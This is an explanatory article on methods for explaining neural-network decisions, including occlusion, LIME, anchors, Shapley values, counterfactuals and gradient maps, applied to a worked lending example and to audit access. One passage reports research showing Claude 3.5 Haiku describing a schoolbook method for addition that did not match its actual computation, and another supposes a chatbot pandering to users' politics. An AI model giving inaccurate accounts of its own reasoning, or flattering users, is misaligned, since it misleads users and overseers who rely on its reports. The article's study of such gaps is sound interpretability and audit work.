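# Explaining the Decisions of Deep Neural Networks: Methods, Company Systems and Use as Audit Evidence

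## What it means to explain a neural network's decision

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers. It may take an encoded X-ray and return the probability of a tumour, or take an encoded loan application and return a credit score. Developers run a training procedure that uses many examples to adjust the numbers inside the function until the outputs are right often enough to be useful. Nobody writes the rules that connect input to output, and the finished network gives an answer without reasons. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to supply those reasons.

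Some researchers say that neural networks cannot be explained, while others say that existing methods already explain them. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) attribute much of this disagreement to different expectations of what an explanation is. The terms are easier to define using a very small network.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a lender scores its applicants with this function:

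`f(x1, x2) = 2 - max(0, 2 - x1 - 2*x2)`

The inputs x1 and x2, also called features, are two facts about the applicant, such as income and savings, scaled so that a higher number never lowers the score. The lender approves applicants who score 1.5 or more and refuses the rest.

The network computes the score in two steps. First, it multiplies x1 by −1 and x2 by −2, adds the products together, adds 2, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The result is an activation, the name for any value a network computes in its inner layers while processing an input. Second, the network multiplies the activation by −1 and adds 2. The three multipliers are the network's weights, and the weights and the two added constants are its five parameters. A real network does the first step many times in parallel to form a layer, and a deep network stacks many layers, each taking the previous layer's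 activations as its input.

For applicant A, at (1, 1), the first step gives 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, so the activation is 0, the score is 2 and the lender approves. For applicant B, at (0.5, 0.25), the first step gives 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the activation is 1, the score is 1 and the lender refuses. An applicant at (0, 0) would score 0. That point is the baseline, the reference input against which an attribution method compares the case it explains.

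The gradient of the score is a list with one number for each input. Each number is the rate at which the score would change if that input alone changed by a tiny amount. A computer with access to the network's weights can calculate the gradient directly.

### Why the weights are no explanation

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, observe that a network can always be explained completely by revealing every operation and parameter, but such an explanation is hard to read. ResNet, their example, was a popular image classifier of the time. It has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Current models are far larger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, describes a network whose weights anyone can download and which uses 52 billion of its parameters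 on any one task. Reading all trillion parameters aloud, at one per second, would take more than 31,000 years. Sheh and Monteath compare a printout of weights and activations to a dump of a computer's memory at every instruction, and write that neither is understandable or efficient enough to be useful for any but trivial problems.

A network's size is only part of what makes its decisions hard to explain. B could know all five parameters of the lender's network and still not know how much of the shortfall to attribute to x1 and how much to x2. B also couldn't tell from the parameters whether to compare herself with the baseline, with A, or with the nearest applicant the lender would approve. Somebody has to choose the comparison and decide what to leave out. Gilpin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between interpretability, meaning a description simple enough for its reader, and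 completeness, meaning how many situations the description lets the reader predict the network's behavior in. They would judge a method by how well it does across the whole range of trade-offs between the two.

### Local or global, post-hoc or built in

A local explanation covers one decision, such as B's refusal, while a global explanation covers the whole model, such as how the score depends on savings across all applicants. A common local explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output.

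A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. The alternative is to build the explanation in by choosing a model whose workings a person can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that built-in explanations are more trustworthy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Some researchers treated these weights as an explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

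A post-hoc procedure can produce an explanation that fits a decision but is wrong. Sheh and Monteath point out that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and only one matches the process behind it. For the lender's network, the rule "the score is twice x1, and x2 does not matter" correctly gives 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the baseline. But the rule is false, because an applicant at (0, 1) scores 2 and gets the loan, while the rule predicts a score of 0 and a refusal. Someone who had seen only A, B and the baseline could not have discovered the error.

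### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think conflating the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) gives the same warning about users in general, who may believe a rationale that the model never followed.

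Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), one computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another, running in parallel, determined its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The arithmetic is sound and most readers would accept the explanation, but it does not describe the computations found in the study. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

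The evidence against the model's account is the researchers' reading of its activations, which is itself an explanation. Anthropic concedes that its tracing captures only a fraction of the computation and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. No current method avoids such limits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test the faithfulness of explanations through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, their results can vary across tasks and models, and validating them remains an open problem.

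Human judgment is not a useful test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the explanations are false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject perfect faithfulness as a goal, because an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it must fail on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of inputs.

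Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must always be faithful. When a service robot surprises its user, Sheh and Monteath would allow an explanation the user will accept in place of the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. For accident investigation and regulatory compliance, they want the true reason. Gilpin and colleagues are stricter, calling it fundamentally unethical to simplify a complex system to win trust when users cannot understand the limits of the simplification. Sheh and Monteath admit that a user may be unable to tell a rationalisation from an account of the real process, which makes their exception for the robot seem riskier.

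### What an explainer can look at

The methods differ most plainly in how much access to the network they need. With black-box access, an explainer can only send the network inputs and read the outputs. For example, it can submit B's application, get a 1, change x2 and submit it again. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) credits such queries with results that are true to how the system would behave in practice. But there are never enough queries to cover every input, so a false rule can match all the results, as the rule about x1 did for three queries.

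*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, along with the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Anyone who downloads a model like Mistral's has this access. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and might include the probabilities behind each output or some of the activations. The paper also describes an arrangement in which outsiders can run any computation they like on the owner's model but cannot copy its parameters.

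Activations allow an auditor to make a different kind of argument. Casper and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for signs of pandering in its conversations. An auditor with access to the activations could try to train a classifier to detect from them whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not treat the two differently.

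*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that even white-box access usually leaves out the training data. Casper and colleagues classify the data as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Without the data, it is hard to say how a model came to work as it does, a question that Sheh and Monteath complained in 2018 XAI had largely forgotten. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know what in the training led to the mistake and where else it might recur, as well as which parts of the image mattered.

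A language model's own words are another source of explanation. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that precedes the final answer. Reading it doesn't require access to the weights, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the things outside evaluators sometimes receive along with black-box access. But a model's words are still output, and the example of adding 36 and 59 is a reason to check them against other evidence.

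### Processing, representation and self-explaining networks

Two methods with the same access to a network may still explain different things. Gilpin and colleagues sort methods into three groups by what they explain.

Explanations of *processing* show why a particular input led to a particular output, much as an execution trace does for an ordinary computer program. A network performs too many operations for a person to follow, so a method has to reduce them. One option is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one and that people read as its explanation. The false rule about x1 was a bad surrogate. Another is to make a salience map, which highlights the parts of the input that matter most.

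Explanations of *representation* describe what information the network holds, much as a programmer might describe a program's data structures. ResNet's billions of operations are organized into only about 100 layers, so researchers can ask what a whole layer encodes, what a single unit responds to, or what a combination of units represents. In 2018 this group had the least research, which Gilpin and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of evaluating such work.

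*Explanation-producing* networks have an architecture or training procedure meant to make them easier to explain. Some expose their attention weights. Others learn from human-written examples to add a sentence beginning with "because". These networks are awkward to test because the explanation is part of the system. If the explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may be in the decision or in the explanation, and a reasonable-looking explanation can hide a bad decision rule. Today's chatbots loosely fit this group because they explain themselves on request, but as the addition case suggests, the explanation may have little to do with the computation.

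### Who wants to know

Which of these explanations is any use depends on who is asking. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, distinguish four audiences by what they know and what they are trying to do:

| Audience | Examples | Knowledge of the domain | Technical knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | Low | High | Analyse, debug and improve the model |
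| Expert users | Doctors, bankers | High | Low | Use the model's output in their own decisions |
| Auditors | Auditors, compliance officers | Medium | Medium | Assess fairness, robustness and compliance |
| People affected | Patients, customers | Low | Low | Understand, contest or come to trust a decision |

Dhar and colleagues generally match global explanations to developers and auditors, and local ones to expert users and the people affected by a decision. One person can belong to several groups, as when a developer helps with an audit.

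A developer, a loan officer and B would each ask a different question about the refusal of B's application. The developer would ask whether the network relies on a spurious signal, something that predicts the label in the data but should not decide the case, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. The answer would lead to new data or another round of training. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score and so would ask, in the terms of *GFGE* (2026), whether the prediction accords with what the profession already knows. B would ask why the application was refused and what to change. A counterfactual explanation answers the second part by describing a changed version of the application that would have been approved. *Information That Matters* (2024) argues that explanations should let people with no knowledge of AI negotiate and contest decisions as well as understand them,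 and suggests that researchers work with the civil-society organisations that already advise people on money and legal matters.

An auditor examines a system against stated criteria, so an explanation of B's case alone is of little use. According to *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), auditors need evidence about the whole system over time. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that auditors and regulators may demand rigorous documentation that the system complies with legal and ethical standards, and warns that the interests of all these parties partly compete. A lender may be content with an explanation that satisfies B, while the auditor needs one that is true and that someone else can check. Yet outside examiners often have the least access to the system. According to Charnock and colleagues, those who evaluate the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities are often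 restricted to black-box access, and get days for the work when they could use weeks.

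## Explanations made by changing the input and watching the output

Methods that need only black-box access work equally well on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a scoring system whose owner reveals only its outputs.

Most of these methods simulate the removal of a feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fitted 26 published methods into one framework and showed that they differ in how they remove features, which output they track, and how they summarise the resulting changes. Most networks accept only complete inputs, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something. The lender's network, for example, cannot score an applicant without a value for x2. The calculations below use the baseline value of 0 as the replacement unless stated otherwise.

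### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded, for each position, the probability an image classifier gave to the correct label. They wanted to know whether the classifier recognised the object or relied on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a picture of a car, covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct label most, even though the strongest response in one of the network's inner layers was to the lettering.

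For applicant A, at (1, 1), replacing x1 with 0 leaves the score at 2, while replacing x2 with 0 lowers it to 1, so occlusion gives (0, 1). These numbers add up to only 1, although A scores 2 points more than the baseline. x1 gets no credit because x2 alone is enough for the full score, yet x1 would have added a point for an applicant without savings. For an applicant at (2, 1), either feature alone is enough for the full 2 points, so removing either one changes nothing and occlusion gives (0, 0).

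Occlusion takes few queries, one for the original input and one for each feature or position of the masking square. But the result depends on the value that replaces the hidden input. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, looked for the smallest sets of pixels that would keep a classifier's output the same with the rest masked. For a photograph of an ibex, they tried four masking values. The model still classified all four resulting pixel sets as "ibex", though none included any part of the animal. No masking value was consistently the best for a given model or dataset.

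Chanchal and colleagues avoided the choice by leaving the picture unchanged and switching off the activations from the region to be hidden. They then pasted the pixel sets onto new backgrounds and counted how often the label stayed the same. On average, their method did 30 to 40% better than the others. But it requires white-box access, and the current version works only for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

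### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes several features at once in many random combinations and fits a surrogate model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, with a 1 for each part that is present.
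2. Switch random selections of the 1s to 0, build the matching inputs and query the model on each.
3. Weight each result by its closeness to the original, using `exp(-D²/σ²)`, where D is the distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using at most K of the parts, and read its coefficients as the explanation.

LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises `L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)`. L is the squared gap between the surrogate and the model f, weighted by the closeness π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

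Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, a spurious signal that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

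For applicant A there are only four combinations of features. The score is 2 with both features present, 1 with x1 alone, 2 with x2 alone and 0 with neither. Suppose a result has weight 1 when both features are present, a when one is missing and a² when both are missing, as LIME's formula gives if D² is the number of missing features. The best-fitting linear model then attributes `a/(1 + a)` to x1 and `1 + a/(1 + a)` to x2. With a very wide kernel, a is close to 1 and the explanation is close to (0.5, 1.5). When a is one half, it is about (0.33, 1.33). As the kernel narrows, the explanation approaches occlusion's (0, 1). The network and the decision are the same throughout, and neither determines the right width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that the width is particularly hard to set when there are many features.

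Random sampling also makes the explanation vary. If the sampler missed the combination with neither feature, a linear model would fit the remaining three results exactly and give (0, 1). The answer would be (0, 2) if the sampler missed x1 alone, and (1, 1) if it missed x2 alone. An input with 50 parts has about a quadrillion combinations, of which LIME might try 5,000. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this noise, but *Regional Explanations* cites several later studies that found different results from run to run.

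*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures how much an explanation varies between runs by repeating it with fresh samples, ranking the parts by importance each time and averaging the correlation between the rankings. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports very consistent coefficients over ten runs on a fault-detection task in energy systems. But agreement between runs is weak evidence of faithfulness, because every run uses the same kernel width and the same stand-ins.

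Even with unlimited samples, a linear surrogate may fit the model poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model could be too curved near the input for any linear fit. They also noted that image patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone is in all of them. Recent variants mostly change the surrogate or the sampling. HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), fits a non-linear surrogate and had significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-shaped network instead, and *ABLE* (2025) builds the local model from adversarial pairs, inputs altered to flip the decision. A more flexible surrogate can follow the model more closely but may be harder for a person to read.

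### Anchors

LIME's coefficients hold near one input, but they don't show how far from that input they still apply. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME may show that "not" pushed a sentiment classifier towards "positive", but a reader would be wrong to assume that "not" has the same effect in "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaces the coefficients with a rule. This rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions that the input meets and that almost always keeps the decision the same, even when other features change. In the example, the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad".

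An anchor's precision is the share of altered inputs meeting the rule that receive the same decision as the original input. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that meet the rule. The algorithm looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that, with high probability, have a precision of at least 0.95.

Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on both features. Half of them reach the 1.5 needed for approval, so an empty rule has a precision of 50% for A's approval. The rule "x2 is at least 0.75" guarantees approval at any x1, so its precision is 100%, and its coverage is 25%. Relaxing it to "x2 is at least 0.65" lowers the precision to 97% and raises the coverage to 35%, so the algorithm would choose the relaxed rule. No rule about x1 alone would be precise enough, because the lender refuses a quarter of applicants even at x1 = 1.

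With many features, there are too many rules to test them all, so the algorithm starts from the empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten best candidates at each step. It concentrates its queries on the candidates it needs to tell apart to find the best. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

On data from the lending site Lending Club, one anchor predicted a bad loan for any credit score of 649 or less. Another predicted a good loan for scores from 649 to 699 and loan amounts between $5,400 and $10,000. In a simulation with new loans, users who applied anchors matched a neural network's predictions 96.7% of the time, against 77% for users who applied LIME's coefficients to every loan, but an average anchor covered only 16.6% of loans. Anchors become almost useless close to a decision boundary. For one person to whom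 an income classifier gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be better in such cases.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracts rules for the whole model rather than for one decision. It breeds sets of if-then rules over many generations, keeping those that best match the network's answers and, in one version, those with fewer conditions. If the training data are missing, it queries the network on random inputs within each feature's normal range, which made the results only slightly worse. The paper tests the method with small networks on three medical datasets. The rule sets sometimes outperformed the network they imitated, especially on unusual cases. Rules that get more cases right must disagree with the network on some cases, which is useful if they replace the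 network but a problem if they are meant to explain it.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion gave A's two features a total of 1 when there were 2 points to explain, and LIME's answer depended on the kernel. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, settles both matters by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. It was meant for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation the players are the M features, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. The value of feature j is:

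`φ_j = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]`

The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in a given set come before j. The second is what j adds when that set is already present.

If x1 is added first, it raises A's score from 0 to 1, and x2 then raises it from 1 to 2. If x2 is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and x1 then adds nothing. The average contributions are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, which add up to A's score of 2. For the applicant at (2, 1), where occlusion assigned zero to both features, the Shapley values are (1, 1).

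Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list the four axioms that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff with all features minus the payoff with none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the payoff gets 0.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of other games, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

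The axioms determine the values only after somebody has chosen the payoff. For example, when B's refusal is explained by comparing her with the baseline, her score of 1 divides into 0.5 for each feature. When A is the baseline instead, her shortfall of 1 point divides into 0.25 for x1 and 0.75 for x2. Both answers satisfy every axiom, and B could reasonably draw different lessons from them.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) unified several earlier attribution methods under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It showed that the coefficients of LIME's linear surrogate are the Shapley values if the regression drops its complexity penalty and weights each combination of s features out of M by `(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]`, where C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. This version is called KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite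 for the combinations with all features and with none, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both. For A, the two coefficients must therefore add up to 2. The closest fit to the scores of 1 for x1 alone and 2 for x2 alone is then (0.5, 1.5), which misses each score by 0.5.

The exact calculation needs the payoff of all 2^M possible sets, which is 4 for the lender's network, about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample, either by averaging what each feature adds across random orders or by running KernelSHAP's regression on randomly selected sets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), sampling orders gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that the errors average out to zero. KernelSHAP usually needs less computation for the same accuracy, but *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution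 to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it is unbiased. It does converge to the right values as the sample grows.

Much recent work tries to get more accurate estimates from the same number of queries, for example by changing which sizes of set are sampled. A standard unbiased form of KernelSHAP is much more likely to sample very small and very large sets, while LeverageSHAP samples every size with equal probability. *Adalina* (2026) derives an optimum for its own family of estimators that lies between the two. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that, with n features, a sample of order n(log n)⁴ for KernelSHAP or n(log n)² for LeverageSHAP is enough for its large-sample account of the error to hold, and both grow far more slowly than 2^n.

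Another improvement is to sample each set together with its complement, the features it leaves out. This helps because, as *PolySHAP* (2026) shows, pairing is equivalent to fitting a surrogate that includes interactions between two features, such as the one between x1 and x2 that complicates A's case. In the paper's experiments, adding interaction terms directly also gave more accurate estimates than KernelSHAP.

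These refinements reduce the error but don't show how much remains. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) avoids drawing the same set twice, which makes it possible to estimate each value's sampling variance. The method is about as accurate as an existing package, so its main advantage is the uncertainty estimate. If the estimated values of two features differ by less than their sampling error, an examiner has no basis for ranking one above the other.

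### What to put in place of a missing feature

The discussion so far has used a single baseline to replace missing features. SHAP normally averages over many replacements from a dataset, which can be chosen in two ways. Independent replacement, also called marginal or interventional, draws the missing features from the whole dataset, regardless of the values of the kept features. Conditional replacement, also called observational, draws only values that plausibly occur with the kept ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, then used independence as an approximation because it is much easier to compute.

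Independent and conditional replacement can disagree even when the values are calculated exactly. Suppose that half of the lender's past applicants were at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), so income and savings always matched. The average score is 1, which leaves 1 point of A's score to explain. With independent replacement, keeping x1 = 1 means averaging the scores at (1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives 1.5. Keeping x2 = 1 gives 2, so the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.75). These values depend on the network's scores for applicants at (1, 0) and (0, 1), who never occur in the data. With conditional replacement, knowing either feature reveals the other, so each alone gives 2 and the values are (0.5, 0.5). The two features get equal credit even though the network puts twice the weight on x2.

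In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how far the second effect can go. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional Shapley values still gave BMI some of the credit, because BMI correlates with the features the model used. This could help someone looking for hidden discrimination, since a model may rely on a forbidden feature through other features that correlate with it. But it would mislead B to hear that a fact the lender never looked at had counted against her.

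Chen and colleagues conclude that which kind of Shapley value to use depends on the question. To represent an applicant's question, they trained a model of loan defaults, ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their average values, in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was bound to favour that ranking. The model was a logistic regression, for which a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change in the log odds from setting that feature to its average.

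Their other example concerns a scientist who cares about the world more than about the model. They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 than independent values did, because the model used only a few genes from each correlated group and independent values gave the others no credit. Covert, Lundberg and Lee go further and argue that only conditional replacement is consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. Lundberg and Lee also wrote the paper with Chen, which calls fidelity to the model the best choice for most explanations.

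Software has largely taken the opposite approach to Covert and colleagues. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for decision trees, default to independent replacement. It adds that packages that do estimate conditional importances give no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

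Conditional values also take a lot of computation, because estimating them accurately usually means training a separate model for each set of features, or 254 models for 8 features. Olsen and Christensen avoid this with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests, and in the rest it came close to the best in a fraction of the time. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) proposes a way to estimate Shapley values without access to the model. This would suit an outsider who cannot send queries, but it could not reveal where the model behaves differently from what the data suggest.

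### Counterfactual explanations

B can learn from an attribution how much each feature counted, but she still has to work out what to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling her what to change directly, with European data-protection law in mind. In their example, a person denied a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

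They find the altered input x' by solving an optimisation problem:

`minimise over x':  λ × (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')`

Here y' is the output the person wants, d measures the distance from the original input x, and λ sets how much reaching y' matters compared with staying close. The procedure solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to y'. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a gradient-based optimiser. Someone who can only query the model has to search by trial and error, and the number of queries depends on the search method.

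The lender approves when x1 + 2·x2 is at least 1.5, and B scores 1. By straight-line distance, the nearest qualifying point is (0.6, 0.45). But B would also be approved if she raised x1 alone by 0.5 or x2 alone by 0.25. All three changes bring her score to 1.5, so B has no single counterfactual. Which change is nearest depends on the distance measure d. If d is the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 distance), the three distances are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.25, so changing x2 alone is nearest.

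Wachter and colleagues prefer the L1 distance because minimizing it tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to explain. They also divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This could reverse the answer for B again. If savings varied less than half as much as income among the lender's applicants, raising income (x1) alone would become the smallest change.

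A changed input can be close to the original and still make no sense. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then looked for small changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answers included race values such as −0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student needed an impossible grade average of −1.6. The answers became readable only after they rescaled the distance and switched to L1. For example, one black student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 33.5 and race changed to white.

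No student can follow that advice, but the counterfactual is good evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. A counterfactual meant as advice must alter only features the person can change, and by realistic amounts. If B's income is fixed for the year, only the change in savings helps her. The method also treats features as independent, although a higher income would probably raise B's savings too. Wachter and colleagues accept this because modelling how features affect each other is very hard. They recommend offering several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest.

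Many programs don't find the closest counterfactual. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, distinguish a strong counterfactual, the nearest input with a different decision, from a weak one, which is any input with a different decision. Ordinary search methods guarantee only the weak kind. B can learn from a strong counterfactual that no smaller change would have worked, while a weak one may show a far larger change than the lender requires.

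A nearest counterfactual that changes a person's race shows an examiner looking for discrimination that the decision depended on race. But the examiner can't conclude that race was irrelevant when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

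## Explanations made from gradients and relevance scores

An examiner with white-box access can get the gradient for every input from one backward pass through the network, the same calculation developers use in training. Occlusion, which changes the inputs one at a time, would need a separate query for each.

### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

The simplest gradient method takes an image classifier's score for one class, computes its gradient with respect to every pixel and draws the result as a heatmap. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write this as `M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x`, where S is the class score. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. A dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can give gradients of opposite sign, so Smilkov and colleagues used absolute values for ordinary photographs. They also capped the most extreme values,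 because a few outlying pixels could otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

For applicant B, at (0.5, 0.25), the gradient is (1, 2), so a small rise in savings lifts her score twice as much as the same rise in income. For applicant A, at (1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0). Her activation is 0 because the sum inside it is −1, and no tiny change to either feature brings that sum above zero. Her savings could fall from 1 to 0.5 without lowering her score. The zeros are correct as rates of change, but anyone who read them as contributions would wrongly conclude that neither income nor savings affected her approval. Researchers use the term saturation for this levelling-off, which is common in large networks.

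Gradient maps are also noisy. They often highlight scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient at one pixel while they altered a photograph too slightly for anyone to see. The gradient swung sharply, although the classifier's label stayed correct throughout. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

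`M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)`

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. Judged by eye on 200 images, the smoothed maps highlighted the object more coherently than plain gradients did. But they acknowledge that the original speckle may have accurately shown that the network depends on scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which still uses SmoothGrad, calls the question unsettled.

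SmoothGrad helps little with A. If both features run from 0 to 1 and the noise is 20% of that range, only about 1.3% of the noisy copies have a nonzero gradient. The average gradient is then about (0.01, 0.03), and roughly half of 50-sample runs would return exactly (0, 0).

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the input. For an input x and a baseline x', the Integrated Gradients attribution to feature i is:

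`IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα`

The integral averages the gradient along a straight line, and the first factor multiplies that average by how far the feature moved.

For A and the baseline (0, 0), both features equal α at every point on the line. The sum inside the activation is 2 − 3α, which reaches zero at α = 2/3. The gradient is (1, 2) up to that point and (0, 0) after it, which averages to (0.67, 1.33). Both features moved by 1, so the attributions are 0.67 for x1 and 1.33 for x2.

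A's attributions add up to 2, the difference between A's score and the baseline's. This property, completeness, always holds for Integrated Gradients and corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values. It can also be used to check the arithmetic, because software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With 10 steps, A's attributions are (0.6, 1.2), and their sum is 10% too low. With 100 steps, it is 1% too low. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to get within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation system.

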